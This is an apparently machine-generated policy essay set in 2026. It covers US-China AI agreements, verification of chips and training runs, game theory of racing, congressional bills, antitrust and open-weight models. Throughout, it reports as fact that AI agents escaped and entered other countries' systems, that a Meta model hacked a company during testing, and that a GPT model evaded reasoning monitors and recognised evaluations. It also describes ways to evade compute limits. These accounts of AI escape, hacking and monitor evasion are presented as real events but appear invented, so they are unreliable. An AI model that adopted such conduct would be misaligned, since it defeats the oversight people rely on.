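| Finland, Netherlands, Norway | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Australia, Singapore, UAE | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| India, South Korea | No | No | No | Yes |
| China | No | No | No | No |

None of these governments joined every initiative. Australia and Singapore did not sign in Paris, although both test advanced models and signed the Call. Italy took part only in the G7 talks, which required no signatures.

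The companies' choices are harder to compare because Ditchley did not name every contributor.

| Company | White House commitment | Paris Declaration | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Contributed |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Contributed |
| Google | Yes | No | Contributed |
| Nvidia | Yes | No | Contributed |
| Microsoft | No | Yes | Contributed |
| Amazon | No | No | Contributed |
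| Meta, xAI | Yes | No | Not named |
| Cohere, Hugging Face, Mistral | No | Yes | Not named |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI took part in all three. Google did not sign the Paris Declaration, although Demis Hassabis had asked for international standards at Evian. Google has therefore not promised other governments that it can shut down a model in training. Its decision does not prove that it opposes the declaration's contents, since it had already accepted outside audits at the White House.

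No Chinese developer appears in the table, although Z.ai had joined the Seoul commitments in 2024.

### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain now wants a much broader agreement. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that AI had reached a "tipping point" and might escape human control. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in January 2027, and ABC News reports that Burnham hopes to negotiate a global AI agreement for leaders to ratify at the summit in Manchester.

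The G20 has an advantage over the Paris group. Its members include the United States, China, India, Germany, Italy and the EU, none of which signed the Paris Declaration, and it covers nearly all the leading frontier developers. Britain is also well placed to negotiate because it has worked with the Americans on supply chains, through the first San Francisco list, and with the French on safety, through the Paris Declaration. Japan is the only other government that signed both.

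But the G20 works by consensus, so the United States could block anything that looked like global governance. China might also object if Britain started with tests that only Western governments had designed.

It is unclear what kind of agreement Burnham has in mind. Countries ratify treaties, but G20 leaders usually issue political declarations. He might aim for something in between, as the G20 did when its leaders endorsed the Basel III rules for banks, but AI does not yet have a finished set of rules for them to endorse.

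Britain should probably start with incident reporting, since the United States and China have already accepted a channel for it. Burnham could ask every G20 government to name an office that receives warnings day and night, and to notify any country whose systems an AI agent has entered. This would fall far short of a global standard for frontier models, but it would give Australia a promise it lacked when OpenAI's agent entered its health database.

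## Why no binding agreement has followed

The G20 agreement that Andy Burnham wants would need the consent of both the United States and China. Each would want proof that the other was keeping its promises, and an American president would need help from Congress to make a promise last. Negotiators would also have to choose tests for models that change every few months, and accept that anyone can already download some capable ones. Several of these obstacles, however, would prevent only a very strict agreement.

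### Checking what a rival is doing

Suppose the United States and China agreed that no developer may train a model above a certain size without telling the other country. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of checking such a promise into four parts. Inspectors have to confirm that declared training runs happened as described, and that the models have the properties their developers claim, such as a low score on a weapons test. They also have to account for everything known data centres were doing, and confirm that no others are hidden.

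| What inspectors check | How | What they could miss | What they could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Chip registers, location signals, satellites, visits | Untraced chips; small or disguised sites | Where a country keeps its computing power |
| Training runs | Repeating part of a run; recording traffic between chips; power meters | Runs split between sites; research on a few chips | Training methods, data and code |
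| Test results | Repeating the test on the same model | Abilities that a model hides or nobody tests for | Ways to attack the model or misuse it |
| Incidents | Reports from victims and developers, logs, whistleblowers | Incidents with no outside victim | Security weaknesses |

#### Chips and data centres

Governments could track new chips fairly easily because so few companies make them. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all the most advanced chips, and only three firms produce the fast memory they need. A treaty could require these companies to register every chip and its buyer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) recommends tracking chips rather than relying on finding secret data centres.

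Buyers can resell chips, so someone also has to check where they end up. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates ten methods that the United States could introduce within about a year. One of the most promising uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A trusted server sends the chip a request that only that chip can answer, then times the reply. A reply within two milliseconds means the chip is within 300 kilometres. The method reveals nothing else about what the chip is doing, but it gives little information about chips in transit or in a warehouse.

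Avellar and Grunewald also rate visits by inspectors as highly effective, though they describe a case that shows how one can fail. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly replaced the smuggled servers with dummies carrying copied labels and serial numbers, and one of them allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection. Inspectors can guard against this by checking that the equipment works. They could also ask the owner, at short notice, to send back a few randomly chosen chips, which a smuggler could not do.

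Chips that already exist are a bigger problem. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, but that around a million would remain unaccounted for.

Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. One automated classifier detected every site in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, but missed all four smaller ones. Ten megawatts can power about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A site with 100 of them fits into a 12-metre container and has no distinctive appearance.

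How much this matters depends on the limit in the agreement. The table shows roughly how long a hidden site would take to exceed two possible limits, assuming that each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and that training uses 40% of that capacity. The higher limit is the threshold for models covered by California's SB 53. The lower limit comes from a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), under which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence until developers could proceed safely.

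| Hidden H100 chips | Can satellites find the site? | Time to reach 10^26 operations | Time to reach 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Usually, unless someone disguises it | 10 months | 3 days |
| 1,000 | Probably not | 8 years | 1 month |
| 100 | No | 79 years | 10 months |

Satellites could therefore help police the higher limit, but someone with a single container of chips could break the lower one in less than a year. Satellites might miss some breaches of the higher limit too, because Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a well-disguised site with as many as 100,000 chips. A developer might also split a training run between many small sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. It is unclear whether this method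 can keep up with the frontier.

#### Training runs

To check a declared training run, inspectors could ask the developer to save copies of the model at regular intervals, along with a record of the data it used. They would then pick one interval and repeat that part of the training. If they got the same result, the record would probably be genuine. But they would have to repeat the training on computers that both countries trusted, and the developer would have to put its most valuable secrets on those computers.

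*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes getting around part of this problem by recording the data that enters and leaves a group of AI chips. These records would give inspectors raw evidence of what the chips did. Inspectors would still need other methods to decide whether the work broke the rules and to find undeclared chips.

Researchers disagree about how soon such methods could be ready. Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty needs most, such as counters built into chips, are the least developed. He cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms and another four to install them in enough data centres. If they had started in April 2026, when he published the paper, they would finish between late 2031 and 2034. Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification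 for International AI Governance*, think governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. The paper proposes adding special-purpose devices to data centres and building one shared centre for confidential analysis.

The shorter estimate seems reasonable for devices that technicians can attach to existing chips, because companies don't have to replace their hardware first. But Baker and colleagues warn that both kinds of device will probably be easy to get around until researchers solve several open problems. Few governments will rely on a device for their security if nobody has tried to break it.

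A ban on certain research would be much harder to verify. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the new algorithms in two leading models with less computing power than eight H100s provide. No satellite or chip register would reveal that work. Larger experiments are easier to notice, and many ideas fail at scale, but inspectors would still have to rely mostly on people.

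#### Test results and incidents

Inspectors confirming a test result first need to know that they have the right model, because a developer could give them a weaker version and sell the stronger one. To allay this suspicion, the developer could publish a digital fingerprint of the model's parameters, which would not reveal the parameters themselves. Inspectors could then compare it with the fingerprint of the model in use.

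Each country would also need someone with the authority to accept the result. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither government has an institution clearly in charge of evaluating frontier models. In Washington, several agencies compete for the role, and in Beijing, at least eight government and military bodies have an interest in it. This is probably easier to fix than the technical problems, but each government would have to fix it for itself.

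Incidents are easier to check when there is a victim, such as Hugging Face in July. If an escaped agent stays inside its developer's own network, employees may be the only witnesses. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, and Scher suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission's, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the fines collected. That programme has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which would matter a lot to an engineer working on a secret government project.

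#### What an inspection gives away

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem in 1963, when they were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. They disagreed partly because inspectors checking for tests could also spy. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

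*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses this case to warn that each improvement in AI verification may create a new problem. Inspectors with better software can detect more violations, but they can also work out more secrets from harmless-looking records. A government that restricts the records to protect its secrets leaves more doubt about its compliance, and opponents of the agreement can then demand more inspections.

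The 1963 treaty also supports a more optimistic view, because the United States and the Soviet Union did ban the tests they could detect from a distance. A government that cannot verify a ban on research could still promise to announce its largest training runs. On 24 November 2026, Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper on what the United States and China could check. It compares approaches based on oversight, technical proof and infrastructure. The researchers accept that some methods are more mature than others and that officials and companies would still have to test them.

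### When each side prefers to race

Verification helps only if both countries want an agreement. Suppose two countries, A and B, each choose whether to limit their most dangerous AI development or race ahead. The numbers in the table are invented, and higher is better.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 0, B gets 8 |
| **A races** | A gets 8, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

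Both states would rather hold back together than race together. But if B holds back, A gets 8 by racing and only 6 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and nothing by holding back. A therefore races whatever it expects B to do. B reasons the same way, and both end up with 2.

Now suppose the two states agree to hold back, and each has a chance p of catching the other cheating before it gains an advantage. A state that catches the other cheating starts racing too, and both get 2 points. The expected score from cheating is then 2p + 8(1 − p), or 8 − 6p, which is less than the 6 points from keeping the agreement whenever p is more than one-third. Cheating is still the better choice at a 20% chance of detection, with an expected score of 6.8, but at 50% the score falls to 5.

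In this example, verification can be far from perfect, but it must be quick enough to find a secret project before it succeeds. Inspections also must not expose too much. Both states would still be better off with the agreement if each lost secrets worth 1 point, but if the secrets were worth 5 points, each state would be left with 1 point and would do better by racing.

Even good verification would not guarantee cooperation. It makes holding back sensible only for a state that expects the other to do the same. If state A expects state B to race regardless of what B signs, A should still race.

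The result changes if A thinks it will win. If A expects 7 points from a race and only 6 from an agreement, it will refuse the agreement even if it could catch every violation. Daley makes the same point about a lead in frontier AI that might prove large and lasting. The state that is behind may welcome an agreement, but the leader has no reason to accept monitoring.

This last case probably explains American policy better than the technical problems do. President Trump said at Evian that America was leading China, and his officials have rejected global governance without first asking whether they could verify it. Nolan reports that other Americans have long believed a pause would give China an advantage. Baker and colleagues observed in 2025 that lawmakers in both countries seemed to be backing away from stricter rules because they feared falling behind.

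Daley sees more room for an agreement in which each side only warns the other about large training runs. Both could keep developing AI, so neither would have to give up a lead, and both would face fewer surprises. The incident channel that the two governments announced in September is a small step toward such an agreement. A serious accident could also make them more willing to cooperate. Baker and colleagues point out that the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led to fairly quick cooperation, even between rivals.

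### Accusations of copying

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

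Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). They have a point, since American developers also train small models on the answers of larger ones. But the dispute is more about permission than technique, because a company that distills a competitor's model instead of its own is taking someone else's work and may be breaking a contract.

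How much Chinese companies have gained from distillation is less clear. One US official told Reuters that Washington saw it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Neither account is conclusive, since the official's would support tighter controls and the other would make the developers look better.

The dispute makes an agreement harder to reach. American officials will hesitate to let Chinese inspectors near a model that they think Chinese companies are already copying. Distillation can also defeat a limit on the computing used in training. Ansari describes how a developer could train a model above the limit, never release it, and use its answers to train a smaller model that stays below the limit. An agreement would therefore have to count the computing used for the first model as well as the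 second.

Copying could also give the United States a reason to negotiate. If Chinese developers can catch up this cheaply, an American lead will not last long, so racing for one is worth less. The two governments could start with a narrow deal in which China acts against companies that use false accounts to copy models, and the United States clarifies which uses it accepts. Neither government has announced anything similar.

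### What Congress would have to do

A US president can negotiate a treaty but needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting to ratify it, or 67 if all 100 take part. This is hard to get even for treaties that a president strongly supports. In 1999 the Senate rejected a treaty banning all nuclear tests by 51 votes to 48, partly because opponents doubted that anyone could verify the ban. In 2010 it approved the New START treaty on nuclear weapons by 71 to 26.

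The Senate's rules are a serious obstacle to a treaty, but the United States can make an agreement binding under international law in other ways. Congress can approve one by ordinary majorities in both houses, as it did in 1972 for the first limits on American and Soviet missiles. A president can also make some agreements alone, though the next president can usually abandon them just as easily.

The larger problem is that the US government has no general power to make developers test their models, so it would need a new law to keep any promise to other countries that every American frontier model would pass a test. Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One would have required transparency, incident reports and outside audits. In the Senate, Republican Josh Hawley and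 Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three stronger proposals that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

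- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models cause unintended harm to others. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.
- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.

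Hashim and colleagues argue that MONITOR would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The administration has rejected mandatory licensing, but in June it blocked Anthropic's new models and made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. A licensing law would at least give companies and allies published rules and a way to challenge decisions.

Any of the three could help make an international agreement binding. MONITOR best fits a treaty on testing, because the regulator could refuse to approve a model that had not passed the agreed test. SAFE AI would be more useful for a treaty that slowed development. FRONTIER would at least create an American regulator for other governments to work with, which they do not have now.

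Companies may try to weaken these bills. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make stopping a dangerous model harder than it is today. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, had written in June that the government should be able to block or reverse a model's release. If Hashim is right, Anthropic privately asked lawmakers for less than Amodei had publicly supported.

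#### What the new Congress could change

All three proposals will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats won both houses in November by wide margins. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to be at the top of the new Congress's agenda (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). Transformer considers strong legislation much more likely than before, though it would still need President Trump's signature (*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, 2026).

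The new Democratic majority can hold hearings, demand documents and bring a bill to a vote. Public opinion would help. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. But opponents in the Senate can usually block a bill that has fewer than 60 votes, and Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. Democrats will almost certainly need Republican support for a treaty too.

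Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law. If President Trump signed it in July 2027, they would begin in January 2029, the month his term ends. Congress also cannot make him negotiate with other countries, but it could let the new regulator accept test results from countries with equivalent rules, so that a later president could reach an agreement more quickly.

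### Competition law

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids American competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, and people who win a case under it can collect three times their losses. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to delay their next models, customers could argue that they had conspired to restrict supply. Dario Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman said that safety work did not have to wait for one.

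On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). They argue that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. The case looks weak because several executives can hold the same opinion without agreeing to act on it, and American law gives competitors wide freedom to lobby the government together. The lawsuit could still make company lawyers more cautious about joint safety work.

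A general antitrust exemption could let companies use safety as an excuse to fix prices or shut out a competitor. Most antitrust experts who answered a business group's question in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Guidance would probably be enough for companies to share test methods and reports of escaped agents, but an agreement to delay models would need more protection.

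Congress has already limited the damages that standards bodies can face, but not those that participating companies can face. Congress could extend the protection to frontier testing and require government officials to attend the meetings. Competition law is an obstacle to a private slowdown, but it would matter much less if governments set the limit themselves, including by treaty, because each company would be obeying the law and would not need an agreement with its rivals.

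### Tests that go out of date

Taylor, who set up the US testing centre and now runs an AI company, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) that AI abilities are growing faster than anyone's capacity to check them. The tests are also difficult to run safely. Over the summer, a Meta model reportedly hacked another company during testing, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had done.

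A limit based on computing power also goes out of date. Ansari notes that the computing used to train the largest models has doubled about every six months, or grown tenfold in about 20 months. After 20 months at that rate, a limit that covers only the largest models today would also cover models trained with a tenth as much computing as the largest. Meanwhile, better methods let developers reach a dangerous level of ability with less computing. The same limit can therefore cover too many harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

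Tests of ability are more direct, but a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. According to OpenAI's system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. This is a serious problem for tests of whether a model will obey its developer, but less serious for tests of whether it can hack, because a model that breaks into a system has proved that it can. A model that fails may still have hidden its ability, so a reassuring result is less reliable than an alarming one.

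Testers can reduce this problem by making tests look more like ordinary work, examining the model's internal activity and training it further on the task to see whether a hidden ability appears. Taylor wants public, standardised testing tools, which would let every country see how others reached a result. Governments would also need some secret tests, as Hassabis proposed in July.

Treaties can cope with changing technical details. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, the parties can tighten limits on listed chemicals by a two-thirds vote, and the change binds every member without another round of ratification. An AI treaty could give a technical committee similar power over its tests, but governments would have to trust the committee, and some would object to losing sovereignty. A treaty that wrote a particular score or amount of computing into its main text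 would be much harder to keep up to date.

### Models that anyone can download

A rule on developers becomes mostly ineffective once they release an open-weight model. Ansari notes that nobody can recall or patch downloaded copies. Users can remove a model's safeguards, and running it takes far fewer chips than training it did. Baker and colleagues describe methods meant for projects that use thousands of chips over several months, so these methods would not detect a criminal running a downloaded model on one server.

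Market bans put little pressure on a developer that gives its model away, and a coalition without China could not make Chinese developers add safeguards before release.

An agreement can still be useful before a model is released. It could require developers to test an open-weight model with its safeguards removed, since some users will remove them. If the model gave too much help with hacking or biological weapons, the developer would have to keep the weights private. Developers could also leave the most dangerous material out of the training data, which is harder to undo than an instruction to refuse. Leaving it out might also reduce useful abilities, and a determined user could try to teach the model the missing material.

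Delaying a model's release would at least give companies time to fix their software. Governments should not promise more than that, because no agreement can remove models that people already have. Trying to remove them would require monitoring ordinary computers, which would be too intrusive for most democracies to accept.

### Which obstacles block which agreements

None of these obstacles prevents every binding agreement. The Council of Europe has already written a treaty on AI, though it is general and has not entered into force. But an agreement would achieve little for frontier models without the United States, where most of their developers are based. The table therefore ranks the obstacles by how much each one blocks an agreement that includes the United States, from most to least.

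| Obstacle | What it blocks | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| US politics and law | Any agreement that binds the United States | A president who wants one, and a testing law from Congress |
| Rivalry | A global agreement, as long as either side expects to win | Doubt that a lead will last, or a serious accident |
| Open-weight models | A strict agreement; they also weaken any that leaves out China | Tests before release, including by Chinese developers |
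| Verification | A strict agreement, especially on research or small training runs | Tested devices, chip registers and protection for whistleblowers |
| Measurement | A strict agreement with fixed limits | A committee that can update the tests |
| Competition law | Private agreements between companies | Guidance, or limits set by governments |

American politics comes first because only the US government could remove much of this obstacle by its own decision. Rivalry comes second because it would not stop the United States from making an agreement with Britain or Japan. These allies trust each other enough to accept weaker verification, and they would probably notice if a large company ignored a testing law.

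Verification is a smaller obstacle to a binding agreement than public debate suggests. Governments need excellent verification methods to enforce a halt in AI development, but much simpler ones to confirm that a country has passed a testing law or reported an attack on another country's hospital. The United States has not accepted even a binding duty to report such attacks, although that duty would require no new chips, satellites or inspectors.
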